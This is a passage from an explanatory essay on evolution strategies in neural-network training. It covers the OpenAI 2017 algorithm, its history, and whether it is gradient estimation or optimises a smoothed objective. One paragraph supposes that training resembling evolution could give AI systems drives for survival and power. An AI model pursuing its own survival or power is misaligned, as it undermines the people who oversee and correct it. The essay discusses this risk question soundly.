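# Evolution strategies: gradient estimation, and what kinship they have with natural selection

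## What an evolution strategy does and where its name comes from

An evolution strategy is a method for improving a list of numbers by trial and error. It adds random noise to copies of the list, scores them, and moves the original towards the copies that scored well. Students in Berlin devised the first evolution strategy in 1964 as an imitation of mutation and selection. In 2017 researchers at the AI company OpenAI trained neural networks with a much simplified version (ES from here on), and other groups have since used it on language models. People disagree about whether this version still deserves its name. In theory, its update estimates a gradient, the same quantity that ordinary neural-network training computes by calculus, but its vocabulary (populations, generations, mutations, fitness) comes from biology.

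### Weights, scores and gradients

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a video game, into an output, such as a joystick move, through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called its weights. A game-playing network of 2017 typically had about a million weights, and a large language model has billions. Training is a search for weights that make the network good at its task, as measured by a score. In a game, the score is the points the network collects from start to finish. We write θ for the whole list of weights, d for the number of weights and F(θ) for the score. Training moves θ through a d-dimensional space to increase F(θ).

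The gradient of F at a given θ is the direction in which the score rises fastest, together with the slope in that direction. With a single weight it is just the slope of a curve. Where the score is a smooth formula of the weights, as in image recognition with labelled pictures, a computer can work out the gradient by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus from the network's output back to its input. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeats small steps along a gradient computed from a random sample of the data. (The word is "descent" because most users minimise an error; climbing a score is the same procedure with the sign reversed.)

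This recipe doesn't work for games, because the joystick goes only up or down, so a tiny change in the weights either leaves the score alone or makes it jump, and the program usually can't differentiate through the game itself. Policy gradient methods get around this problem by adding randomness to the actions, while ES adds it to the weights. Policy gradient methods belong to reinforcement learning, which is training on reward instead of correct answers. The network, or "policy", outputs a probability for each move; the computer samples a move, plays on, and afterwards uses backpropagation to make the moves that led to reward more probable. TRPO and A3C, which OpenAI compared with ES in 2017, work this way, as do PPO and GRPO, the usual choices for language models.

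### The algorithm

*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) gives the algorithm in six lines. The user picks a perturbation size σ (the standard deviation of the noise on each weight), a population size n, a learning rate α and an initial θ. Each step then runs as follows.

1. Draw n noise vectors ε₁, …, εₙ. Each is a list of d independent random numbers from the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
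2. Build n perturbed copies of the network, with weights θ + σεᵢ. Let each copy play a complete episode and record its score Fᵢ.
3. Multiply every noise vector by the score of its copy, add up the products and divide by nσ. The result is a single vector with d entries.
4. Add α times that vector to θ, throw the copies away and start again.

In one line:

θ ← θ + α · (1/(nσ)) · Σᵢ Fᵢεᵢ

Only θ passes from one step to the next. Every copy is discarded, however well it scored, and its score affects the next θ only by weighting that copy's noise in the sum.

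OpenAI's blog post announcing the work, *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017), describes the procedure as "guess and check" on parameters. The method optimizes a function that takes a million numbers and returns one, and it assumes nothing about how the function works. The post also notes that ES is an unusual policy gradient method in which the agent takes a single action, outputting a full list of weights. An ordinary policy gradient method makes a new random choice at every time step, and Salimans and colleagues estimate that the variance of its gradient estimate therefore grows almost in proportion to the length of the episode. ES makes its random choice once per episode, so the corresponding variance term does not grow with episode length. They recommend ES for long tasks in which actions have lasting effects.

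In the working version, the program also scores the copy with −ε for every noise vector ε. These mirrored pairs reduce the variance of the estimate because the update subtracts one score from the other, which cancels whatever the two have in common.

The program also replaces raw scores with ranks before the update. A copy with an enormous score then counts only as first in its group, which keeps outliers from moving θ too far and makes training less likely to settle early on a poor local peak. But the update no longer reflects the steepness of the slope in its original units.

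Shared random seeds made the method fast by reducing how much data the machines had to send each other. A computer generates random noise from a short number, the seed, and the same seed always produces the same noise. Each machine in the cluster has the seeds of all the others, so after an episode it broadcasts only its score, a single number. The other machines rebuild the noise behind that score, and all of them compute the same update. A policy gradient method spread over many machines has to send whole gradients, which contain one number for every weight.

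Salimans and colleagues kept σ fixed throughout training because they saw no benefit from adapting it. The noise also has to change what the network does. On some Atari games, the perturbed copies tended to press one button whatever was on the screen, so the algorithm had few differences in behaviour to learn from. Normalising the signals inside the network in a different way fixed this for most games.

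### One step by hand

As an example, suppose a network has a single weight x and its score is f(x) = −(x − 3)², which peaks at x = 3. The search starts at x = 0, where the score is −9 and the true slope, −2(x − 3), is 6. It uses σ = 0.5 and one mirrored pair with noise +1 and −1.

The two copies sit at 0.5 and −0.5. Their scores are −(2.5)² = −6.25 and −(3.5)² = −12.25. With n = 2, the third line of the algorithm gives

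(1/(2 × 0.5)) × [(−6.25)(+1) + (−12.25)(−1)] = 6,

which is the true slope, although nothing in the calculation used a derivative. With a learning rate of 0.1, x moves to 0.6 and the score rises from −9 to −5.76. If ranks replaced the scores, say +½ for the better copy and −½ for the worse, the estimate would be 1: still uphill, but no longer the slope.

Pairing the copies cancels large errors in their separate estimates. The formula gives −6.25/0.5 = −12.5 from the first copy alone, which points away from the hilltop, and 24.5 from the second alone. The average of the two is 6.

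The answer was exact partly because of a convenient choice of noise. For a pair with noise +ε and −ε, the scores are −(0.5ε − 3)² and −(0.5ε + 3)². They differ by 6ε, and multiplying by ε and dividing by 2σ = 1 gives an estimate of 6ε². Noise of 0.5 yields 1.5 and noise of 2 yields 24. Under the normal distribution ε² averages 1, so the estimate averages 6, the true slope. Its standard deviation for one pair is 6√2, or about 8.5, which is larger than the slope. Averaging over a hundred pairs reduces the standard deviation to about 0.85.

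None of this error comes from the size of σ. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) shows that for any quadratic score and any σ, the difference within a mirrored pair, divided by 2σ, equals the exact slope along the noise direction. σ does matter on a landscape with more complicated bends. The paper also shows that where the landscape is locally straight, the expected squared error from one pair with d weights is d + 1 times the squared length of the gradient. With one weight that is 2 × 36 = 72, about the square of the 8.5 above. With a million weights, the estimate from a single pair is almost all noise, which is why ES looked hopeless for large networks.

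### From a wind tunnel to a search distribution

The three students at the Technical University of Berlin, Peter Bienert, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, wanted to find shapes with minimal drag by letting a robot adjust a flexible model in a wind tunnel. Nobody could then solve this problem from the equations of turbulent flow. They tested the idea on a jointed plate, which they expected to have the least drag when flat. Adjusting one joint at a time left the plate stuck in an S-shaped fold, and so did a gradient-type strategy. Rechenberg then suggested making small random changes and keeping only those that helped. This was the first trial of the evolution strategy, and it succeeded where the gradient-type strategy had failed.

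Beyer and Schwefel (2002), in *Evolution strategies*, reduce the procedure to two rules. The first is to change all the variables at once, mostly slightly and at random. The second is to keep the new set if it is no worse than the old one, and otherwise return to the old one. The first rule seemed to the students to resemble mutation, and the second modelled the "survival of the fittest". The version with one parent and one offspring per round is the (1 + 1) strategy.

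Later versions borrowed more from biology. Schwefel introduced populations of µ parents and λ offspring. In the (µ + λ) scheme, the best µ individuals from both generations survive. In the (µ, λ) scheme, the best µ offspring always replace the parents, even if the parents are better. This requires more offspring than parents, a surplus that Beyer and Schwefel connect with natural selection in "a strict Darwinian sense". An offspring can combine the traits of several parents. Individuals usually also carry their own mutation strength, which offspring inherit in altered form, so selection tunes the mutation strength along with the solution. To design a steam nozzle, the Berlin group also imitated gene duplication and deletion so that the number of variables could evolve. But Beyer and Schwefel compare the selection step itself to animal or plant breeding, because a fixed rule allows only the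 highest-scoring individuals to reproduce.

These strategies have something like lineages, which the next two developments removed. In CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation), which Nikolaus Hansen and Andreas Ostermeier published in 2001, each generation consists of random samples around a single mean. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016) still calls the samples offspring, but none of them produces offspring of its own. The program ranks them and makes the new mean a weighted average of the best. Most of the algorithm is devoted to shaping the noise. A covariance matrix stretches and rotates the cloud of samples to fit the landscape, making it long in the direction of a ridge and narrow across it, and a separate rule adjusts the overall step size. *Integer Natural Evolution Strategies* (2026) still ranks CMA-ES as the state of the art among evolution strategies for continuous problems.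 CMA-ES does not extend easily to whole networks, since a full covariance matrix for a million weights has about 500 billion distinct entries.

Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, went on to drop the population as the thing that evolves. What their method keeps and updates is the probability distribution from which the samples come, and the question becomes how the average score changes when the distribution shifts. They answer it with an identity known as the log-likelihood trick:

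∇ E[F(z)] = E[F(z) · ∇ log π(z)]

Here z is a sampled list of weights, π(z) is the probability density of drawing it, E is the average over all draws, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters of the distribution. The right-hand side uses scores but no derivative of F, so F can be discontinuous. If the distribution is normal with mean θ and fixed standard deviation σ, then for a sample z = θ + σε, the term ∇ log π(z) is ε/σ. Substituting this and replacing the average with a mean over n samples gives the third line of the OpenAI algorithm. ES therefore climbs the smoothed objective, which is the average score over all perturbed copies around θ, rather than the score of θ itself.

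Wierstra and colleagues did not recommend this plain form. Its updates grow as 1/σ, so they overshoot when σ has to shrink for the search to settle on a peak. They instead used the "natural" gradient of the title, which measures a step by how much it changes the distribution rather than the parameters. The problem mostly disappears when σ is fixed, because the natural gradient for the mean is then the plain gradient times σ², a constant factor that the learning rate can absorb.

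With these parts removed, the OpenAI version has only a round cloud of fixed size whose mean moves. Salimans and colleagues nevertheless introduce evolution strategies as search procedures inspired by nature, in which a program mutates "genotypes" and evaluates their "fitness". The OpenAI post, which shares most of its authors with the paper, says that ES "has very little to do with biological evolution". It acknowledges that, at an abstract level, successful individuals dictate the distribution of future generations, but advises readers to think of ES as black-box optimisation.

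### The 2017 results and after

The work of Salimans and colleagues drew attention for its speed. They trained a simulated three-dimensional humanoid to walk in about 11 hours on one 18-core machine, and in 10 minutes or less on 1,440 cores across 80 machines. Training time fell in proportion to the number of cores.

In simulation, ES needed about seven times as much experience as TRPO to reach the same final score with a hopping robot and almost eight times as much with a two-legged walker, but less than a third as much with a swimming robot. With a humanoid robot, ES also found gaits, such as walking sideways or backwards, that the team never saw with TRPO.

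The comparison with A3C covered 51 Atari games, and ES did better on 23 and worse on 28. ES trained for about an hour per game on 720 cores, while A3C trained for a day. ES used a billion frames per game and A3C used 320 million, but the amount of computation was about the same because ES skips backpropagation. Their scores differed widely on some games. ES scored 11,200 on *Kangaroo* against 106 for A3C, and 9.5 on *Breakout* against 551.6.

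In all these tasks, the rival method must also estimate its gradient from noisy samples. ES was not competitive where backpropagation could compute the gradient directly. In OpenAI's preliminary tests on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, it was up to 1,000 times slower than backpropagation.

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of language models with billions of weights, using only 30 perturbed copies per step. In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion weights. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) used populations of more than a million to train a small language model from scratch in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*.

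That makes an old question about the name relevant to a newer argument about AI risk. Some people hold that the drives for survival and power (lasting tendencies to seek them across many situations) come from evolution and not from intelligence. On this view, a very capable system could lack these drives if its training did not resemble evolution in whatever respect produces them. Developers who switch from policy gradients to ES would then take on a new risk if ES resembles evolution in that respect, but not if ES is gradient estimation with a biological name.

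## The view that evolution strategies estimate a gradient by finite differences

On this view, an ES update is an ordinary gradient step with a lot of noise, and the population is used to estimate the slope. The simplest way to estimate a slope is by finite differences, which means evaluating a function at two nearby points and dividing the change in its value by the distance between them. If the view is right, ES should train a network much as a noisy version of SGD would, and the biological terms don't describe anything that SGD lacks.

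### From scores to slopes

ES climbs the smoothed objective J(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)], and the log-likelihood trick gives its gradient. The trick is short to derive. The average score is the integral of F(z)π(z) over all possible lists of weights z. Only the density π depends on θ, so the gradient of the average is the integral of F(z)∇π(z). By the chain rule, ∇ log π = ∇π/π. We can therefore replace ∇π with π∇ log π, which turns the integral back into an average, E[F(z)∇ log π(z)]. For the normal noise of ES, this gives

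∇J(θ) = (1/σ) · E[F(θ + σε) ε]

This doesn't look like a slope yet, because each term contains a single score. But ε averages zero, so F(θ)ε also averages zero, and we can subtract F(θ) from every score without changing the result:

∇J(θ) = E[ ((F(θ + σε) − F(θ)) / σ) · ε ]

The fraction is a finite difference, the change in score between θ and a perturbed copy divided by the size of the noise. Salimans and colleagues make the same subtraction and conclude that ES can be interpreted as "randomized finite differences in high-dimensional space". In their blog post, they call the success of ES surprising because the method resembles "simple hill-climbing in a high-dimensional space based only on finite differences".

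Multiplying by ε and averaging turns these slopes into a gradient. If F is smooth and σ is small, the fraction is close to ε₁g₁ + ε₂g₂ + … + ε_d g_d, where g is the gradient at θ. This sum is the slope along ε times the length of ε. Multiplying it by ε₁ and averaging leaves only g₁, because the entries of ε are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, so ε₁² averages 1 and the product of any two different entries averages 0. The same holds for every other weight.

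The subtraction doesn't change the average estimate, but it makes each sample far more useful. In the one-weight example of the previous section, the two copies gave estimates of −12.5 and 24.5 for a slope of 6. After subtracting the score at the starting point, −9, they give 5.5 and 6.5. Gupta (2026), in *Center-of-Mass Interpretation of Evolution Strategies*, works out the general effect of using raw scores. They add a random vector to the update. Its typical length is proportional to the average score and to √(d/n), and it carries almost no information about which direction is better. Subtracting the population's mean score removes this vector, and so does using mirrored pairs. A mirrored pair replaces the fraction with (F(θ + σε) − F(θ − σε))/(2σ), called a central difference in numerical analysis.

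Textbook finite differences changes one weight at a time, so a network with a million weights must play more than a million games before each step. ES changes all the weights at once and can take a step after any number of games. A method can also change any number of weights between these extremes. Salimans and colleagues suggest that, for very large networks, each machine could change only some of the weights, and they note that if each machine changed just one, the method would be pure finite differences.

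### One estimator with several names

Other fields had reached the same formula without drawing on biology. Salimans and colleagues list three earlier names for it. James Spall published it in 1992 as simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). Frank Sehnke and colleagues called it parameter-exploring policy gradients in 2010. Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny, who analysed it mathematically in 2011, called it zero-order (or zeroth-order) gradient estimation, because it uses the function's values but not its derivatives. *Guided evolutionary strategies*, a 2018 paper on improving the estimator, introduces plain ES as "stochastic finite differences". Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018) argue against this view in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, but grant that SPSA is similar to ES in implementation.

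In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) describe ES as a version of basic random search with complicated enhancements. They say the basic method is at least 50 years old and that several research communities have rediscovered it. Basic random search uses the same update as ES with mirrored pairs and raw scores.

They then tested this simple method on the simulated robots OpenAI had used. They divided each step by the standard deviation of the scores, normalised the robot's sensor readings and ignored directions in which neither copy did well. Instead of a neural network, they trained a linear controller, which multiplies the sensor readings by a single matrix. The hopping robot reached OpenAI's target score after 2 million time steps, compared with 31.6 million for ES, and the two-legged walker took 8.1 million, compared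 with 37.9 million. Random search also needed fewer steps than TRPO on three of the four robots in the comparison.

These results show that finite differences are enough for tasks that made ES well known. They don't isolate the effect of the algorithm, since the controllers differed too. The figures also come from only three random seeds, and the researchers had tuned the settings on those same seeds. Over 100 new seeds, the method trained the walker successfully only 20% of the time. The conference version, *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning* (2018), concludes that the usual assessment of performance on these benchmarks is optimistic.

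Mania and colleagues also note that the program OpenAI ran differs from the derivation. It replaces scores with ranks and passes the result to Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step separately for each weight. Both changes alter the direction of the step, which makes it hard to say exactly what the program is maximising. The language-model version of Qiu and colleagues is easier to analyse in one respect, because it subtracts the mean score and divides by the standard deviation, which changes the length of the step but not its direction.

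A more basic worry is that the estimate is noisy when there are far more weights than directions. Salimans and colleagues acknowledge that the resemblance to finite differences suggests poor scaling, and cite Nesterov and Spokoiny's result that the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of weights for general non-smooth problems. They reply that the difficulty of the problem matters more than the number of weights. For example, giving a linear model every input twice doubles its weights but makes the problem no harder. This argument makes the success of ES plausible but doesn't establish how accurate its gradient estimates are.

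### Comparing ES with the exact gradient

Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, measured this directly. They trained a network with 3,274,634 weights on the MNIST digits, where backpropagation gives the exact gradient. At every step they drew 50 images and calculated the gradient on those images in two ways, by backpropagation and by ES with σ = 0.002 and 10,000 perturbed copies of the network. They called the copies "pseudo-offspring" because the algorithm merges them back into a single point instead of letting them reproduce. They updated the weights using only the ES estimate and kept the exact gradient for comparison.

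The correlation between the two averaged 3.9% and hardly varied over 2,000 steps, on a scale where 100% means the same direction and 0% means no relation. Even so, the network learned to classify 96.99% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.69% for SGD after the same number of steps. SGD's direction is also imprecise, since exact gradients from two different batches of 50 images had an average correlation of only 39.04%.

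Zhang and colleagues next tested whether the ES estimate was more than the gradient plus noise. They added independent random noise to the exact gradient, enough to lower its correlation with the original to the level of the ES estimate. When they trained one network with this noisy SGD and another with ES on the same sequence of images, the two learning curves were almost identical. Even the small rises and dips matched, so these must have come from the choice of images and not from the perturbations. This is the best experimental evidence for the finite-difference view, since a program with no population, no scoring of variants and no selection closely reproduced the ES learning curve. The result is for one task and a small σ, and Zhang and colleagues themselves say that a small σ makes ES similar to finite differences.

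The noisy SGD was also much faster to run, so they used it to predict how ES would perform over 40,000 steps. With a 4% correlation it reached 98.39% accuracy, and with 20% it reached 98.99%, close to the 99.11% of SGD without added noise. To find how many copies ES would need for a 20% correlation, they held θ fixed and added copies a thousand at a time until they reached it, at about 274,000 copies.

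### Where 3.9% comes from

Zhang and colleagues report these correlations as measurements and do not derive them, but a short calculation reproduces both.

Take m random directions and assume that σ is small enough for the score to be a straight slope over the distance of a perturbation. Each direction yields the estimate (ε·g)ε, where ε·g is the slope term from above. Its average is g, and its expected squared error is (d + 1)|g|², the result of Kaya and Hashemi from the previous section. Averaging over m independent directions divides the squared error by m. The estimate therefore has an expected squared length of about |g|²(1 + (d + 1)/m), while its component along the true gradient has length |g| on average. Dividing that component by the whole length gives the correlation:

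correlation ≈ 1/√(1 + (d + 1)/m) ≈ √(m/(m + d))

For d = 3,274,634, the formula gives 3.9% with 10,000 copies (5,000 mirrored pairs) and 20.0% with 274,000 copies (137,000 pairs).

Judging by the numbers, the copies very likely came in mirrored pairs, as they did in OpenAI's program, though the paper never states this. With independent copies and the mean score subtracted, 10,000 copies would have given a correlation of 5.5%, and 20% would have taken about 136,000. With independent copies and raw scores, the correlation would have depended on the size of the error and the steepness of the slope, both of which change greatly during training. The formula doesn't contain either of these or σ, which explains why the measured correlation stayed so steady.

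Another of their results fits less well. To save time, they perturbed only one block of up to 5,000 weights in each copy. By the same reasoning, 50,000 such copies should give a correlation of about 8.7%, since each block receives about 38 pairs. Yet the accuracy only equalled that of 10,000 copies with every weight perturbed. The formula assumes perfectly accurate scores, and changing 5,000 of three million weights barely changes the score, so rounding error may explain the shortfall. Zhang and colleagues reported only accuracy and speed for this version, not its correlation.

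The formula also implies that larger networks need more copies. Lenc, Elsen and colleagues at DeepMind found this pattern in *Non-Differentiable Supervised Learning with Evolution Strategies and Hybrid Methods* (2019), using a method related to ES that uses ranks and adapts the noise on each weight. With 1,000 copies per step on MNIST, a network of about 30,000 weights reached 98.57% accuracy and one of about 3 million reached 96.54%. With 50,000 copies, the gap shrank, with the smaller network reaching 99.16% and the larger one 98.81%. SGD did slightly better with the larger network than with the smaller one.

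The next test was CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs. Trained with ES, a network of 358,629 weights reached 80.03% accuracy with 10,000 copies per step and 89.48% with 200,000, slightly above the 88.7% of SGD. One would expect this improvement if the additional copies were averaging out errors in a gradient. ES needed a lot of computation, though. Even with 20,000 copies, a single step took about 20 seconds on 50 graphics processors.

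### When every copy is worse

Language models seem to be an exception, because Qiu and colleagues used only 30 copies for billions of weights. With 7 billion weights and 30 independent copies, the formula gives a correlation of less than 0.01%. This might suggest that ES is doing something else there, such as finding a few good copies and moving towards them.

In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found evidence against that explanation. They used ES to train Qwen 2.5 7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, on small Sudoku puzzles and on an arithmetic game called Countdown. Partway through each run, all 30 perturbed copies began to score worse than the unperturbed model at nearly every step, yet the model kept improving. The same happened with a different language model, and with a 60,000-weight network trained on MNIST with 16 copies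 per step.

Their explanation depends on the fact that random noise vectors in many dimensions all have almost the same length, so the copies lie at almost the same distance from the model. Once the model is fairly good, moving that far in any direction lowers its score by a similar amount, but slightly less for copies whose noise happens to point partly uphill. Subtracting the mean score removes the shared loss and leaves the differences used in a finite-difference estimate. Selection in the style of the 1964 strategy would have stalled at this point, because it keeps a new variant only if it is no worse than its parent.

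Dailey and colleagues also tried picking the best of the 30 copies and taking a small step in its direction. This worked too, because the best copy's direction points partly uphill even when the copy is worse than its parent. But it improved the model more slowly than using the weighted average of all 30.

They then explain how such a poor estimate can be useful by splitting each update into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. On a straight slope, with standardised scores, the part along the gradient has an expected length of α, the learning rate, however many copies there are. The other part, which is useless, has a length of about α√((d − 1)/n), so adding copies shortens only this part. The ratio of the two lengths gives the same correlation formula as above, with n in place of m because the copies are not mirrored. For 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the useless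 part is about 15,000 times as long as the useful one.

That need not ruin training, because a random step of this length does harm only to the extent that the score curves downwards in the directions of the step, and in a pretrained language model most directions hardly affect the score. In the Sudoku experiment, the improvement per step rose with the number of copies and levelled off at about 30 copies, when the noise was already too small to matter.

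Dailey and colleagues call this a new optimisation paradigm, with a mechanism different from gradient descent, and don't count it as support for the gradient view. The method does waste more of each step than gradient descent, and its gradient estimate is inaccurate. But in their own equations, all the expected improvement comes from the component of the step along the gradient, and the rest of the step can only reduce that improvement, as it would in a very noisy gradient step.

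### The proof of convergence to finite differences

Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences*, offer a general argument in place of experiments. They compare ES with a finite-difference method that uses the same random perturbations. Write v = σε for a perturbation and |v| for its length. For each copy, the finite-difference method divides the change in score by the distance travelled, which gives a slope, and multiplies that slope by a vector of length 1 pointing towards the copy:

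finite differences: average of (v/|v|) · (F(θ + v) − F(θ))/|v|

ES: average of v · F(θ + v)

ES also divides by σ², but the learning rate can absorb this constant. The two remaining differences are that the finite-difference method divides by |v| twice and that it subtracts F(θ). The proof deals with them in turn.

1. The length |v| is random, but in many dimensions it is nearly constant. Its mean approaches σ√d as d grows, while its variance approaches σ²/2. With σ = 0.02 and a million weights, the mean length is 20 and the standard deviation is about 0.014.
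2. Dividing by |v| twice is therefore almost the same as dividing every term by one fixed number. Multiplying through by that number leaves the average of v · (F(θ + v) − F(θ)).
3. This differs from the ES formula only by F(θ) times the average of the perturbations. That average is a normally distributed vector with mean zero, and each of its entries has a standard deviation of σ/√n. By the law of large numbers, the difference disappears as the number of copies grows.

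The two methods therefore compute the same thing up to a constant factor. The last step needs more care than the paper's title suggests, because it depends on the number of copies, n, as well as the number of weights, d. Each entry of the leftover vector shrinks as n grows, but the length of the whole vector is proportional to √(d/n), as in Gupta's calculation, so it increases if d grows while n stays fixed. In practice this matters little, because using mirrored pairs or subtracting the mean score removes the leftover vector.

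*A Scalable Finite Difference Method for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Raisbeck and Lee, 2022) uses this equivalence to keep results from slow machines. When many machines run ES together, a slow one may still be testing a copy of an old θ after the others have moved on to a new one. The ES formula cannot use that score, because it assumes that the copies are centred on the current θ. A finite difference requires only two points and their scores, so Allen and colleagues divide the change in score between the current θ and the outdated copy by the distance between them. The machines then do not have to wait or throw results away. However, outdated copies lie disproportionately in the direction the search has come from, which biases the estimate.

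The proof is limited because it compares ES with finite differences over the same distance, which isn't small. Each weight changes by only about σ, but the whole perturbation has a length of σ√d, or 20 in the example above. Finite differences over a long distance need not equal the gradient at θ. For f(x) = x³ at x = 0, the true slope is 0, yet a central difference with step h gives (h³ + h³)/(2h) = h². Another method using the same step could also give h², and both would be wrong about the slope. Sarkar and colleagues construct a function for which the gap between the ES gradient and the true one is proportional to σ√d.

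Raisbeck and colleagues acknowledge that ES and finite differences share a gradient in high dimensions, but that it approximates the gradient at θ only if σ is small. Allen and colleagues add that the two methods estimate different gradients. ES gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the smoothed objective at any σ, while finite differences give a biased estimate of the gradient at θ, and the bias shrinks with the size of the perturbations.

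Raisbeck and colleagues nevertheless doubt that the smoothing explains the success of ES. They argue that if large perturbations helped, finite differences with equally large perturbations would help just as much. They also knew of no evidence that ES works where it fails to approximate the true gradient. But their argument stretches the meaning of "finite differences". Lehman and colleagues use the term for methods that make tiny changes to find the slope at a single point, and a method that uses large perturbations does not measure that slope.

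## The view that evolution strategies optimise an average over many nearby networks

Lehman and colleagues at Uber AI Labs accept that ES follows a gradient, but argue that it is the gradient of a different function. Gradient descent and traditional finite differences improve F(θ), the score of a single network, whereas ES improves the smoothed objective J(θ), the average score of perturbed copies around θ. Following the slope of J can therefore lead a search to a different place than following the slope of F.

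Because σ stays fixed, ES can't shrink this cloud to fit a spot where only very precise weights work. Suppose two paths through weight space lead to equally high scores, but one requires more precise weights than the other. With a large enough σ, ES can follow only the more tolerant path. Lehman and colleagues conclude that ES moves towards robust weights, which still work when noise disturbs them.

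Uber AI Labs announced this paper together with the MNIST study by Zhang, Clune and Stanley, which supplied the best evidence for the finite-difference view. The two papers are compatible because they used different amounts of noise, with σ at 0.002 on MNIST and 0.02 in the main experiment of Lehman and colleagues. In the announcement, *Welcoming the Era of Deep Neuroevolution*, Stanley and Clune (2017) describe ES as optimising "a cloud in the search space" where SGD optimises a point, but add that this requires large enough perturbations.

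### Two peaks

Suppose a network has a single weight x and its score has two bell-shaped peaks. One has height 10 and width 0.1, and the other has height 6 and width 1. Each follows the formula h·exp(−(x − c)²/(2s²)), where h is the height, s the width and c the centre. The best single value of x is at the top of the narrow peak.

Averaging such a peak over Gaussian noise gives another bell curve with the same area and a width of √(s² + σ²). Since it is wider, it must also be lower, and its height is

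h · s/√(s² + σ²)

At σ = 0.02, the narrow peak is still higher after smoothing, at about 9.8 compared with 6.0 for the broad one. At σ = 0.5, the broad peak is higher, at about 5.4 compared with 2.0. The smoothed heights are equal at σ ≈ 0.135.

ES may not reach the higher smoothed peak, because it takes small steps uphill from wherever it starts. For example, ES might start on top of the narrow peak in a landscape that is the sum of the two, with σ = 0.5 and enough copies for a good estimate. If the centres are 2 apart, the smoothed landscape rises all the way to the broad peak, so ES moves away from the highest point of the original landscape. If they are 3 apart, a small smoothed peak remains near the narrow one, and ES stays there. Exact gradient ascent stays on the narrow peak in both cases.

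Noise shrinks a peak's height by the same factor for each weight. If the peaks had these widths in each of 100 directions, noise of σ = 0.02 would lower the narrow peak from 10 to about 1.4 and the broad one only from 6 to 5.9. Whether a given σ counts as small therefore depends on the number of weights as well as the shape of the peaks.

### Five toy landscapes

Lehman and colleagues drew five landscapes with two weights each and compared ES with finite differences, which estimated the slope for each weight separately.

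| Landscape | ES with large σ | ES with smaller σ | Finite differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donut: a hill with a zero-score hole at the summit | σ = 0.16: settles in the middle of the hole | σ = 0.04: keeps most copies clear of the hole; σ = 0.002: settles at its edge | Settle at the edge |
| Narrowing Path: a ridge that gets higher and narrower | σ = 0.12: stops early | Gets further as σ falls | Follow the whole path |
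| Fleeting Peaks: small peaks on the way to the highest one | σ = 0.16: passes the small peaks and reaches the highest | σ = 0.048: jumps from peak to peak and sticks on the last small one; σ = 0.002: sticks on the first | Stick on a small peak |
| Gradient Gap: a slope interrupted by a flat strip of zero score | σ = 0.18: crosses the strip | Does not cross | Do not cross |
| Gradient Cliff: the same slope with nothing beyond the edge | Stays on the high ground | Stops as in Gradient Gap | Stop as in Gradient Gap |

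On the Donut, ES moved θ to a point that itself scores zero, because most of the copies around it land on the high-scoring ring. This is the right answer if the aim is a good average, but users of ES normally want a single network, and θ is a bad one.

Finite differences also crossed the gap without any cloud when given momentum of 0.8 or more. Momentum, a common addition to gradient descent, keeps a search moving in directions that have helped before. But on Gradient Cliff, the same momentum carried the search over the edge and further into the zero-score area. ES with a large σ crossed a zero-score area only when there was something to reach on the far side, because some of its copies had landed there and scored well.

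Lehman and colleagues designed these landscapes to highlight the difference, and they conclude that neither method is best on all of them. The landscapes also have only two weights, so a modest number of copies can sample the neighbourhood in every direction, which isn't possible for a real network.

### The walking robot

Their main experiment used the simulated humanoid from OpenAI's tests and a network with two hidden layers of 256 units and about 167,000 weights. They compared ES with TRPO, which adds no noise to the weights. As a control, they also tested a genetic algorithm, which mutates weights with the same kind of noise as ES but rewards each copy only for its own score. They trained ten networks with each method and used the version of each that scored about 6,000, which indicates competent walking.

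They scored each network over 1,000 trials, made 1,000 perturbed copies of it with σ = 0.02, and ran every copy 100 times. They measured robustness as the median score of the copies divided by the score of the original. A value of 0.5 means the typical copy walks half as well as the original.

ES was significantly more robust than either of the others (p < 0.01). The genetic algorithm had trained with much smaller mutations (σ = 0.00224), so the team also tested the genetic algorithm's networks with noise of that size. Those networks still did worse than the ES networks under the larger noise. TRPO was significantly more robust than the genetic algorithm at both noise levels, although TRPO never perturbs weights. Random mutation of the weights is therefore not enough to produce robust networks.

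The robustness of the ES networks was a side effect, since Lehman and colleagues took σ = 0.02 from OpenAI, which had chosen it for performance. The genetic algorithm failed to train with larger mutations because too few of the mutated copies still worked. This suggests that robust regions are not everywhere in this weight space.

The experiment is good evidence that ES found different networks, but weaker evidence that smoothing was the cause, because TRPO and ES differ in many other ways. The test also added the same amount of noise to every network regardless of the size of its weights, so a network with larger weights could have seemed more robust just because the noise was relatively smaller. Comparing ES at large and small σ would have been a cleaner test, but Lehman and colleagues note that this task is so noisy that the effects of small perturbations could be lost.

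They also speculate that robustness to noise in the weights might help against noise in the environment or new opponents, or let a user store the weights with fewer digits. It is unclear whether this robustness persists in large networks. Dailey and colleagues found that noise of the size used in training hurt their language models more as ES training went on.

### Survival of the flattest

Evolving populations show a similar effect when mutations are frequent. Claus Wilke, Chris Adami and colleagues demonstrated it in 2001 with digital organisms, short computer programs that copy themselves with random errors and compete for processor time. According to Caltech, the team evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the pairs, the dominant program from the low-mutation population copied itself at least 1.5 times as fast as its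 counterpart.

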